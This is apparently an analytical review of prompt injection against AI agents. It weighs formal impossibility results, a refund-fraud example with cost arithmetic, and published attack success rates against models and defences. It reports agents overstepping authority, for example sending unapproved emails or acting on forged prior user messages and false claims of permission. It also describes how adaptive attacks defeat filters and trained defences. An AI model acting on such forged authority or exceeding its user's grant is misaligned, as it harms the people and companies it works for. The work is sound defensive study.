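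Bhatt and colleagues also prove a version for finite sets that does not assume continuity. If a rewriter leaves safe inputs alone and makes every unsafe one safe, it must turn at least two different inputs into the same text. This is correct, but it is hardly a weakness, since a rewriter that replaces every hostile email with the same short notice is designed to do this. They say such a defence works by losing information, and point out that any logging of attacks has to happen before the rewriting.

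They used their own measurements to simulate a defence that the theorem doesn't rule out, because it moves prompts in jumps. They scored GPT-3.5 Turbo's responses to prompts on a grid, arranged by how indirectly each prompt asked for unsafe content and how much it appealed to authority. Of the 82 cells they filled, 66 were unsafe. They then calculated how many would stay unsafe if the defence could move prompts a limited number of steps across the grid towards safety. The number fell to 55 with one step, three with five steps and none with eight. But the calculation only moved points on the grid, and a program that rewrites real prompts might do much worse.

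The theorem also doesn't cover defences that refuse a suspicious input instead of rewriting it. Bhatt and colleagues make clear that it doesn't cover training, changes to the model's architecture, output filters or human review either. They checked their proofs with Lean, software that verifies each logical step. A mistake in the reasoning is therefore unlikely, but the check can't establish that real defences fit the assumptions.

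### Behaviours that training makes rare

Training is the defence that model developers rely on most, and Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, tried to find its limits. They treat a trained model as a mixture of two text generators, one well behaved and the other badly behaved:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Wolf and colleagues treat the model's probability distribution over texts, P, as a weighted mix of a bad generator, P₋, and a good one, P₊. The weight of P₋ before any prompt is α, which training makes small. They prove that if α is above zero and the two generators are different enough, some prompt will make the whole model behave almost as badly as P₋.

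The idea is that a prompt shifts the weights in the way that evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses. If a prompt contains a sentence that the bad generator would be far more likely to write than the good one, the model's continuation will lean towards the bad generator. Another such sentence shifts it further. The theorem gives a number of sentences that is enough:

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

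Here β is a lower bound on how much a typical sentence from the bad generator adds to the logarithm of the odds, and ε is how close the model has to come to the bad generator's behaviour. Suppose α is one in a billion, β is 5 and ε is 0.01. Each sentence multiplies the odds by about 150, and the formula gives a little over five sentences. If better training made α a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only about 1.4 more sentences. So making a bad behaviour much rarer in ordinary use may give little protection against someone who is trying to cause it.

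Wolf and colleagues extend the theorem to common safeguards and show that none of them makes the attack impossible. A developer's standing instructions lengthen the necessary attack roughly in proportion to their own length. In a conversation, the model's refusals count as evidence for the good generator, so the attacker must write enough to outweigh them. Having the model write n answers and choosing the best adds only log n to the sum in the brackets.

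The researchers tested the theory on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. They had no natural way to extract the model's bad component, so they trained a copy to behave badly and used text from the copy as the attack. The behaviours they tested were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. The original model behaved like the copy after about three sentences, and a standard safety prompt delayed this by about one sentence. The model had no tools, so the test doesn't show that a few sentences in an email would get an agent to pay a false claim.

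Wolf and colleagues summarise their theorem as covering any behaviour that has some probability of occurring, but the proof also requires that the bad generator stay bad whatever it reads, and that each new sentence continue to distinguish it from the good one. Suppose the refund assistant pays a wrong claim once in a million emails because of random errors unrelated to the wording. No wording could make those errors more likely, even though their probability is above zero. Whether trained models contain a persistently bad generator is an empirical question. Wolf and colleagues found that Llama models represent positive and negative statements in separate clusters, which is consistent with this, but they leave further tests to future work.

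The theorem doesn't apply if training removes the behaviour altogether. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length might also help, because the guarantee holds only for prompts that are long enough. But a useful assistant would have to accept ordinary emails, which are longer than the five sentences in the example.

### A proof about injection itself

In all the results so far, failure means that a model produces, or is asked for, something that a policy forbids. Bhatt and colleagues mention prompt injection in their subtitle, but they too scored requests for unsafe content. A hijacked agent may break no such policy. If it issues an €80 refund, the payment itself is ordinary, and the only problem is that the wrong person caused it.

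Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), independent researchers, address injection directly in their preprint *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*. They define a property called semantic-faithful control, which requires a model to make the same decisions about refusing, calling tools and writing to its memory when two untrusted texts have the same meaning. For example, translating an email or adding meaningless characters to it should not affect whether an assistant makes a payment. They argue that no model can guarantee this property if it processes instructions and data in one shared representation.

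Their argument starts from the fact that a word such as "you" becomes the same list of numbers whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. If trusted and untrusted text overlap in this way, even the best possible classifier will sometimes mistake one for the other. With equal amounts of both, its error rate is ½(1 − d), where d measures how different the distributions of trusted and untrusted text are. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap, so at d = 0.9 the classifier would be wrong 5% of the time. The untrusted text also has to influence the model's decisions for the model to respond to it. Developers therefore have to train the model to ignore irrelevant differences in wording. But they can train it on only a finite number of wordings, and the number of possible ones is practically unlimited, so good behaviour on the training texts doesn't guarantee good behaviour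 on the rest.

Pant and colleagues prove the overlap only for the numbers that represent single words. They assume it for the later stages, where the model combines words with their context. They measured the separation between system prompts and user messages inside Llama 3.1 8B and found that it was greatest at layer 8 and shrank towards the last layer they tested. They interpret this as continuing overlap, but two groups that don't overlap at all can also score well below the maximum on their measure.

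The last step of the proof has a more serious gap. Pant and colleagues show that correct behaviour on a finite set of texts can't certify correct behaviour on all of them. They then conclude that the model fails on some text outside the set. This doesn't follow, because the model could behave correctly on every text even if no finite set can prove it. The argument supports the weaker claim that training alone can't guarantee correct behaviour. In their small test, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B refused all five attacks. The attacks did change the length and phrasing of the answers, which shows that untrusted text influences a model's output but not that it can always control it.

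Semantic-faithful control is also different from resistance to injection. An assistant that answers a question in plain English but refuses the same question in an unusual encoding violates the property, although nobody has hijacked it. An assistant with the property could still pay every false claim written in plain English, because the property allows decisions to depend on what a text means. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument about claims that an agent cannot verify is more relevant to the refund email.

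Pant and colleagues list several kinds of system that their theorem doesn't cover. One would use separate encoders for trusted and untrusted text, and another would structurally prevent untrusted text from reaching the computations that control the agent. Developers can also leave the model unchanged and have separate software decide which tool calls to allow. So even if the proof were complete, it would support the first premise for today's kind of model but not the second premise, about containment.

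### "Some attack exists" and "attacks are common"

Even if these proofs had no gaps, a company would still not know how often an email would fool its refund assistant or how much that would cost.

Even infinitely many mistakes may do no harm, since a guard could be right about every text shorter than a million pages and wrong about infinitely many longer ones. Amer and colleagues show that for any pattern of use and any error rate above zero, there is a guard that blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than that rate. It stores the correct verdicts for a large finite set of the most likely texts and blocks everything else. No general method can construct such a guard for an undecidable policy, but its existence means that the impossibility of a perfect guard sets no lower limit above zero on the average error.

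Averages can also understate the risk, because attackers don't choose texts at random. If a model fails on only one email in a trillion, but an attacker finds that email and sends it to ten thousand companies, the failure is no longer rare. Amer and colleagues therefore give a separate formula for attacks, in which the expected loss per use is at least the product of the share of uses that come from an attacker, the attacker's chance of success, and the smallest loss from a success.

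For the refund assistant, suppose that one email in a thousand is hostile, one hostile email in fifty succeeds, and each success costs €80. The company then loses an average of €80 for every 50,000 emails. If every hostile email succeeded, the loss would be €4,000. Some text fools the assistant in both cases, so the company can't work out which loss to expect from a proof that such text exists.

Two of the theorems give quantities, but not the ones the company needs. Wolf and colleagues calculate how long an attack has to be, not how hard it is to find. In their test, they trained a copy of the target model to behave badly and used it to write the attack, but someone attacking a commercial agent may have no access to the underlying model. Bhatt and colleagues prove that under certain conditions the unsafe region has a size greater than zero, but it could be extremely small. That size is also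 measured in an abstract space of prompts, so it isn't the share of real emails that fall inside the region.

Anyone who enters the right text can open a password-protected account. Banks use passwords anyway because they can calculate how many guesses an attacker would need and can lock the account after a few wrong ones. None of these proofs provides a similar figure for attacks on language models, so they can't establish whether a successful injection is easy or hard to find.

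## Requests that an agent cannot verify

An attacker doesn't need to find a rare text if an ordinary lie works. The claim of approval in the refund email concerns something that supposedly happened elsewhere in the company. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian base their case against complete prevention on claims of this kind. Even a perfect separation of instructions from data wouldn't reveal whether the department head approved anything.

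### When a payment is appropriate

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian start from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Under this theory, the norms of a setting determine whether someone may pass on information. A laboratory may send a patient's test results to the patient's doctor, for example, but not to the patient's employer. Five parameters describe a transfer: the sender, the receiver, the subject (the person the information is about), the type of information, and the condition that permits the transfer, which Nissenbaum calls the transmission principle. Changing any one of them can make an appropriate transfer inappropriate.

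Nissenbaum's theory is about disclosing information. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend it to everything an agent does at someone's request, so it also covers the refund:

| Parameter | Question about the agent's action | Refund email |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who is making the request? | The person claiming the refund |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The owner of the bank account in the email |
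| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake? | The company, which would lose the money |
| Information type | What is the action? | Paying a travel refund |
| Transmission principle | What authority permits it? | The department head's approval |

An attacker can lie about any of these. For example, a stranger can pose as an employee, or a real employee can invent the approval. Many cruder attacks also involve such a lie, as when an attacker disguises text as a message from the developer.

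An attacker can also appeal to consequences instead of claiming to have permission. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian imagine an email that asks the assistant to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may take their business elsewhere. A quick confirmation is in the user's interest if this is true, but an attacker could have made it up to get the assistant to comply, and the assistant may have no evidence either way.

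### Two situations that look the same

Suppose the assistant has made every check available to it. It now has the email, the company's travel policy, its memory of earlier work and the results of its checks. Together these are its observation. In one possible situation, the department head really did approve the claim. In another, a thief invented the approval, and the assistant's observation is exactly the same. The theorem is about pairs of situations like this:

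(chance of paying the forged claim) + (chance of blocking the genuine claim) = 1

This follows because the assistant observes the same thing in both situations and so pays with the same probability, p, in both. It therefore pays the forged claim with probability p and blocks the genuine one with probability 1 − p, and these two probabilities add up to 1.

If an assistant cannot tell a genuine request from a forged one, it is equally likely to obey either. Its chance of refusing the genuine request and its chance of obeying the forged one therefore add up to one, so at least one of them must be a half or more. An assistant that follows a fixed rule will either always refuse the genuine request or always obey the forged one. Making the assistant more suspicious lowers its chance of obeying the forged request but raises its chance of refusing the genuine one by the same amount.

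The proof doesn't depend on how language models work, so it would apply equally to an ordinary program, a human being or a model that nobody has invented yet. It therefore supports the fourth premise, that the problem will outlast current technology, better than the proofs about guards and filters do. But it applies only if the two situations look identical to the agent, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian concede that such pairs may not exist in every deployment. Whether they exist depends on what the agent can check, what the attacker can control and which norm applies. If the assistant learns from a reliable source whether the department head approved the claim, the two situations no longer look identical and the theorem doesn't cover them.

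They also prove that if every available set of checks leaves at least one action with an identical pair, no choice of checks can remove the trade-off entirely, though again someone would have to show that the condition holds. They expect this kind of ambiguity to become more common as agents gain autonomy, because attackers can invent endless contexts and each check covers only some of them. That is plausible for an agent with an open-ended job. The refund assistant is in a better position because the company only has to verify the few facts that would justify a payment, not everything an email might say.

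### What an unverified claim is worth

The theorem treats the two errors as equals, but a company has to pay for them, and they may cost very different amounts. Suppose the assistant receives 1,000 requests that it can't tell apart, of which 990 are genuine and 10 are forgeries. Handling a genuine request is worth €5 to the company, mostly in staff time. Paying a forgery costs €200. The assistant can only treat them all alike:

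- If it pays them all, the company gains 990 × €5 = €4,950 and loses 10 × €200 = €2,000, so it is €2,950 better off.
- If it pays none, the company gains and loses nothing.

The company should let the assistant pay, even though it will pay all ten forgeries. If each forgery costs €2,000 instead, the company loses €20,000 to forgeries and ends up €15,050 worse off overall, so the assistant shouldn't pay any of the requests. Paying a random half of them would halve each result. The theorem holds whichever amount a forgery costs, so it can't determine which requests an agent should act on.

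In general, acting is worthwhile if

(1 − q) × V > q × L

where q is the share of forgeries, V is the value of handling a genuine request and L is the loss from a forgery. With 1% forgeries and a value of €5, the company breaks even at a loss of €495 per forgery. It can also work out how many forgeries it can tolerate. At €200 each, it still gains with 24 forgeries in every 1,000 requests. At €2,000 each, it can afford only two.

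But the share of forgeries may change. If thieves learn that the assistant pays everyone who claims to have approval, more of them will write in, and they will ask for as much as it will pay. A company that relied on last year's figures could lose money quickly, so it would need to cap the payments and watch for a rise in fraud.

When the possible loss is very large, the calculation also requires an estimate of how often requests are forged that nobody is likely to have. If a single forged request could cost €5 million and a genuine one is still worth €5, acting on requests is worthwhile only if no more than about one in a million is forged. A company that gets 1,000 requests a month would need 83 years to receive a million, so it could hardly establish from its own records that forgeries are that rare. This is a good reason to accept the third premise for some actions, but a weak reason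 to prevent an assistant from making small payments such as train fares.

### How agents handled claims of authority

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also tested how current detectors and models handle such claims. They had a language model write 4,200 pairs of business emails to someone with an email assistant. The emails in each pair differed in only one clause. One email claimed that the assistant already had authority to act, for instance under a company policy, while the other merely said that an automated reply would be fine.

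Two injection detectors from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, scored all 8,400 emails for suspicion. A detector's AUROC here is the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen email that claims authority than to a randomly chosen one that doesn't. A perfect detector would have an AUROC of 1, and random guessing would give 0.5. Prompt Guard had an AUROC of 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 had 0.59.

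Such low scores are unsurprising, because these detectors look for the typical wording of injections, which the emails didn't contain. Someone could probably train a detector to flag claims of authority, but it would also flag the true ones, since a detector that reads only the email can't check what the department head did. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) similarly says the task is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

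The researchers then gave the emails to two models. The user had asked only for a summary or something similar, so the models should have sent nothing. Llama 3.3 70B replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed authority and 49.8% of those that didn't. SecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training against injection, replied to 88.2% and 85.1% respectively. The false claims therefore made little difference. Both models sent email far too often with or without them, which is a simpler fault than being unable to detect a lie.

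SecAlign's training also made it less likely to flag injections. The researchers asked both models to summarise 4,300 emails containing injections that people had written for a public contest, and to flag anything suspicious. Neither model sent a reply, but Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign only 54.6%. *Security–Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) also found that SecAlign resists injections largely by ignoring the text that contains them. This works against a hidden command but not for refund claims, which the assistant has to read.

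### An attacker that revises its emails

In one of the paper's tests, a copy of Claude Sonnet 4.6 attacked an email assistant based on the same model. The assistant's user had not authorised it to send anything, but the attacker wrote an email claiming that the assistant had permission. A judge model then assessed the assistant's response and suggested improvements, and the attacker tried again. The attack counted as successful if the assistant sent an email.

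The researchers chose 150 scenarios at random and gave the attacker three series of up to 15 attempts at each scenario. The attacker succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, whereas the original emails had succeeded in only 0.67%, or one in 150. The attacker's first email was enough in 61.4% of cases. The best emails, sent to other models without further changes, worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases, on GPT-5.2 in 89.3% and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

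Claude usually recognised when a claim of permission came from an outsider. The attacker most often got around this by forging an earlier message in which the user gave permission. Claude then treated the attacker's words as the user's own.

Several features of the test made the attacker's job easier. The attacker could read the assistant's standing instructions and got up to 45 attempts with detailed feedback, whereas a real attacker may get no reply. The assistant was instructed to act directly, without asking the user whether to send. It also could not look up the earlier message, although an office assistant with mailbox access could search the sent mail. Many of these pairs of situations were identical only because the test left out an obvious check.

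The harm was also mild. In an example the researchers print in full, the assistant confirms that a team attended a training course. It had rejected an earlier version of the request on the grounds that a formal audit record needed the user's personal approval. An assistant might be even more careful with a payment, but the experiment didn't include any payments.

In a variant of the test, the attacker was supposed to use only arguments about consequences and duties, without inventing any permission. It rarely succeeded against Claude but succeeded in 79.0% of cases against GPT-5.2. The attacker sometimes broke the rule and claimed that the user had agreed, so Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian don't treat this figure as a firm measurement. The assistant was also allowed to ask the user when it was unsure, which may partly explain why Claude did so much better.

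All the emails were synthetic and both tests used a single kind of email assistant, so 96.7% is not an estimate of how often real emails would succeed. But false claims of authority also appear outside the laboratory. OpenAI says the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble the tricks people use on each other. It gives the example of an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, which told the reader that their assistant had "full authorization" to process employee profiles. In testing, the email worked on ChatGPT half the time.

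### Mistakes that a clear instruction can prevent

Agents also overstepped their authority when nobody lied to them. With a model's help, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 conversations in which a user lets an assistant handle certain requests from a colleague. In one, the user allows the assistant to fetch standard reports for a colleague in accounting, who later asks it to approve a travel expense. The assistant should check with the user before approving the expense.

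With no earlier requests in the conversation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out 29.9% of these out-of-scope requests, Gemini 3 Pro 32.2% and GPT-5.4 36.2%. With one to ten earlier permitted requests, the rates fell to 7.0%, 24.2% and 24.5%. The models still carried out more than 90% of permitted requests, so they hadn't simply become reluctant to act. But the researchers warn that an attacker who took part in the early exchanges could teach the assistant the wrong limits.

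In another test, a colleague forwarded an outsider's email and asked the assistant both to complete a permitted internal task, such as updating a record, and to send the outsider an answer that the user hadn't approved. GPT-5.2 sent the answer in 65% of 100 scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude in 6%. When the user added a sentence saying they had to approve messages to outsiders, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12%, and the other two models never sent the answer.

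The assistant made these errors because it misjudged how much freedom the user meant to give it, and one clear sentence was often enough to correct this. It didn't lack a fact about the outside world, so the theorem has little to do with these errors. Users often give vague instructions, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out, and a rule that is too broad will also block useful work. But a software company can include a clear rule by default, and errors that an extra sentence can remove are not evidence of a permanent limit.

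### What a check can settle

A company can avoid the limit set by the theorem by giving its assistant better evidence. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian name three ways to do this: using cryptographic signatures, checking outside records and asking the user. Each would stop the simple version of the refund fraud, but none fully solves the problem.

With a digital signature, the department head's computer uses a secret key to sign the approval, and the payment software checks that the signature matches. A thief without the key can't produce a valid signature. The signature should cover the claimant, the amount and the trip, or the thief could attach a genuine approval to a different claim. It should also cover a claim number that works only once. A signature can't show that the trip took place or that the department head read the claim before signing, and it doesn't protect against someone who steals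 the key.

A verified name is also much better evidence of who is making a request than a display name. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a test by Shapira and colleagues in which an impostor took full control of an agent's identity and rules by changing a display name.

Checking a record is often simpler. If department heads enter approvals in an expense system that claimants can't edit, the assistant can look up the claim there and ignore any mention of approval in the email. But a record can be wrong or out of date, and many facts in an email from another company won't be in any database that the assistant can read. Some honest claimants will also have to wait because their department head approved the trip in conversation and forgot to enter the approval.

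The assistant also has to read the record correctly. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, found that false data disguised as trusted data fooled agents in up to 50.0% of attempts, even with defences that held the success rate of injected instructions to between 0.0% and 0.7%. A lookup is therefore safer if ordinary software compares the claim with the record and refuses the payment when they don't match, whatever the model concludes about the approval.

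Asking a person works if that person knows the answer. The employee who uses the assistant may not know whether the department head approved a claim, so the assistant has to ask the department head. People also approve requests carelessly, as most of the testers did in Anthropic's study of permission requests. An agent that asks about every payment has no autonomy over payments, although it may still save time on the rest of the work.

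The software may also do something other than what the person approved. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examined 17 published security flaws of this kind. In 12 of them, the product did something beyond what the approval named, displayed or recorded. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after someone had changed a script, a setting or something else it depended on. The study selected cases where approval had failed, so it can't tell us how often this happens. The cases do show that "Approve this refund?" is a poor question unless the software displays the amount and the account and can pay only that amount to that account. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) discusses linking approvals to effects in this way.

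Having a user in the conversation doesn't necessarily make an agent safer. *DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 35 tasks, including work at a support desk where the agent must not give a refund without verification. Across all the tasks, attacks succeeded 26.9% of the time when the agent worked alone and 41.1% when it also dealt with a simulated user. In most tasks the user was not the attacker. The two set-ups differed in several ways, so the user's presence may not have caused the higher rate. The simulated user was also a small model, which may have been easier to mislead than a careful employee.

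An imperfect check can still be worth paying for. Suppose each forgery among the same 1,000 requests costs €2,000, and a check that costs €1 per request catches nine of the ten forgeries and never rejects a genuine claim. The company gains €4,950 from the genuine claims, loses €2,000 to the remaining forgery and spends €1,000 on checks, so it is €1,950 better off. Without the check, it would have lost €15,050 by paying every request. The assistant can now pay claims that it had to refuse before.

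### The clerk with the same email

A human clerk who had only the refund email would face the same two possible situations, and the same theorem would apply. OpenAI compares its agents to customer-support workers who can give refunds. The employer expects these workers to believe some false claims, such as that a refund never arrived, so it uses software to limit how much they can refund. Such limits are one way that organisations cope with some fraud.

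The clerk usually has more information than the email contains, since she knows her colleagues and can ask them. A company could give an assistant similar information by connecting it to the staff calendar, travel bookings and approval records. OpenAI expects that a "maximally intelligent" model would resist this kind of manipulation better than a person. Intelligence might help a model notice small inconsistencies or choose a better check, but it can't help when the genuine and forged situations look identical to it.

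If the clerk and the assistant have the same evidence and make the same payments, the theorem is no reason to trust the assistant less. Justifying a stricter limit on the assistant would require evidence that lies fool it more often than they fool the clerk, or do more damage when they succeed.

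## How often agents are hijacked in tests and in use

Comparing the assistant with the clerk requires numbers, and researchers have published many for the assistant. The attack success rates they report range from zero to more than 95%, sometimes for the same model. Much of this variation arises because researchers count different things.

### Eight rates for one model

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a public contest in which 464 people tried to hijack 13 models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The security company Gray Swan ran the contest with several model developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* covers another Gray Swan test, which used especially strong attacks. Anthropic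 also tested Opus 4.5 in a web browser, where an automated attacker got 100 attempts in each simulated environment.

| Test of Claude Opus 4.5 | What the rate counts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public contest (Dziemian and colleagues) | All attempts | 0.5% |
| Same contest | Scenarios in which any attempt worked | 35.1% |
| Replay of attacks from the contest | Attacks that had already worked on some model | 2.5% |
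| Strong attacks (The Decoder) | One attempt | 4.7% |
| Same test | Up to 10 attempts | 33.6% |
| Same test | Up to 100 attempts | 63% |
| Browser (Anthropic's own figures) | Attacks the model met, without safeguards | 8.0% |
| Same test | Attacks the model met, with the newest safeguards | 1.4% |

All eight figures can be right, because some are rates per attempt and others are rates per scenario. A rate per attempt measures how often an attacker succeeds with a single chance, while a rate per scenario allows repeated tries until something works. A thief who emails the refund assistant and waits for money is closer to the first case, and one who buys the same software to practise on is closer to the second.

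The success rate per attempt also depends on which attempts are counted. Participants in the contest could try a text on a model and submit it for judging only if the response suggested it had worked. They made 271,588 different attempts, submitted 67,634 of them and succeeded 8,648 times, which is 3.2% of the attempts or 12.8% of the submissions. Dziemian and colleagues use the lower figure.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. In most of the contest's scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and gave the user a final reply that didn't reveal it. Software checked the action, and a judge model scored the reply. Under this rule, 8.5% of attacks on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded, but the model carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts.

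An attack success rate doesn't measure whether the agent still did its job. For example, an email assistant that ignored every email would have a rate of zero but be useless.

### AgentDojo and its fixed attacks

Many researchers test agents and defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks. The first version, described in *AgentDojo* (2024), had 97 tasks and 629 security tests covering office work, banking, travel booking and the messaging service Slack.

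*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains how a test works. The agent gets an ordinary request, such as to summarise the unread emails and forward the summary to a team leader. One of the emails contains text the attacker wrote to make the agent do something else, such as send calendar entries to an outside server. When the agent has finished, ordinary software checks what it did, for example whether it sent an email or moved money, so no language model has to judge the outcome.

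The test also gives the agent the attacker's task as a normal user request, to check whether the agent can do it. A model that can't make bank transfers will have a low attack success rate on fraudulent transfers even if it doesn't resist prompt injection, and that rate might rise as the model becomes more capable.

AgentDojo remains in wide use. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), for example, tested 13 models from six providers on all four kinds of AgentDojo task. But *AgentDojo* described its original attacks as relatively simple. Once a fixed set of attacks is public, a developer can also train a model to resist them or a filter to recognise them, and neither will necessarily work on new attacks.

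Public contests can produce more varied attacks, because contestants revise the ones that fail. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of attacks from one such contest. But replaying the dataset on a new model is again a fixed test, since nobody revises the attacks against that model.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, using attacks adapted to each one. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

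In each of the researchers' automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes texts, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the best texts to propose new ones. In the search version, a language model rewrites the most promising texts. In another, the attacking model is trained on its successes. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

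Some of the defences only change the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but the search attack raised the rate above 95% for both defences.

Defences that train the model to resist injections did no better. SecAlign had reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search attack reached 96%. The search attack also beat StruQ in every case the researchers tried.

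They also tested four filters that scan text for injections. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them, including Google's Model Armor, and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. The attacker had an advantage here because it could see how suspicious the filter rated each text. Many of the successful texts looked like ordinary office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked many harmless messages.

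The last two defences rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel gives a detector model the incoming text and an instruction to repeat a secret word. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably taken control of it. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If the agent makes the same tool call, the call probably came from the untrusted text. The attack got past Data Sentinel every time. It got past MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how the defence worked and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

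The search attack succeeded in 69% of a selected group of scenarios and defences, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

These results are a good reason to distrust a near-zero rate that comes only from fixed attacks. They are less useful for estimating how often a thief would succeed against the refund assistant. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a lot of computing power, and they say they were testing whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break. Two of the 12 defences were also designed to stop jailbreaks rather than injection. The researchers still recommend filters, which stop some unsophisticated attacks, as one layer of defence.

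All 12 defences try to prevent the model from being fooled or to detect attempts to fool it, and none restricts what a fooled agent can do. The study therefore supports the argument's first premise, that some text will fool any model, but provides little evidence about the second, that nobody can contain a fooled agent without making it useless.

### What the large contests found

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a large public contest that Gray Swan held that year, in which participants competed for money to make AI agents break their rules. Some attacks were direct, such as a user persuading a medical assistant to reveal another patient's records. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Zou reports 60,000 violations on Gray Swan's platform, or one in every 25 chats. These totals probably come from the same contest. The summary of his talk also gives a success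 rate of 100%. Both rates can be correct if attackers eventually broke every agent but failed in about 96% of individual chats.

The later contest that included Opus 4.5 tested only indirect injection. It used 41 scenarios, including four from a trial round that the results exclude. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools such as email or shopping software, in 15 it wrote code, and in eight it operated a computer through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The attacker controlled part of one email, file, web page or similar source. In one scenario, the agent checked the user's inbox for urgent messages, and the attacker tried to make it hide a contract deadline.

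Attackers hijacked every model at least some of the time, with success rates per attempt ranging from 0.5% against Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. They succeeded in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios against Opus 4.5 and in all 37 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model can resist more than nine in ten attempts and still be hijacked in almost every scenario if the attacker keeps trying. Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the model used with Model Armor when Nasr and colleagues got past that defense more than 90% of the time.

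Throughout the contest, the number of successful attacks against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. But a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so a different group might have produced different success rates.

Across all models, attacks worked in 4.82% of attempts when the agent used tools, 3.13% when it operated a computer and 2.51% when it wrote code. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that attacks on coding agents worked least often because the scenarios resembled conversations from the models' safety training. The order varied by model. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro worked in 16.2% of attempts when it operated a computer, nearly twice the rate when it used tools.

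The researchers then tried 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 of these that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. So testing a strong model with attacks written for weak ones can make it look safer than it is. Success is also partly luck, since an attack that has worked on a model once may fail on the same model the next time.

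More capable models were not clearly safer. Models' scores on a difficult science test were only weakly related to how often attacks on them succeeded, and that relation could easily have been chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. How a company trains its models seems to matter more than how capable they are.

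Attackers in the contest could read the conversation before writing their text, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would usually have to guess both, so Dziemian and colleagues consider the rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind. But attackers in the contest had only one turn with the agent, so the rates don't bound what someone could do over a longer exchange of emails.

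All of the harmful actions were also clearly against the user's wishes, even when they resembled the agent's normal work, so a careful reader of the conversation could have worked out that the agent shouldn't do them. The refund email is different because whether the payment is right depends on whether the department head approved it. A model that resisted every attack in this contest could still pay false claims.

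### Rates for the models of 2026

The most detailed recent figures come from system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 appeared in July, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) followed in September. Both include results on attacks that Gray Swan collected in contests in 2026, but the companies used different selections, with 1,130 attacks in Anthropic's and 1,810 in OpenAI's.

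For coding and computer use, Anthropic also used Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which learns from its attempts. Professional testers wrote the attacks for the browser test. Some rows of the table include Anthropic's safeguards. The company's "probes" check what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and auto mode adds the classifier that can block dangerous tool calls.

| Setting | Model | One attempt | Many attempts | Published by |
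|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, tools and computer use (1,130 attacks) | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | Anthropic |
| Same | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 | Anthropic |
| Same | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | Anthropic |
| Coding, tools and computer use (1,810 attacks) | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 27.0% within 15 | OpenAI |
| Same | GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% within 15 | OpenAI |
| Coding | Claude Opus 5 alone | 0.56% | 13 of 40 scenarios within 200 | Anthropic |
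| Coding | Claude Opus 5 with probes | 0.18% | 4 of 40 scenarios within 200 | Anthropic |
| Computer use | Claude Opus 5 alone | 0.54% | 1 of 14 scenarios within 200 | Anthropic |
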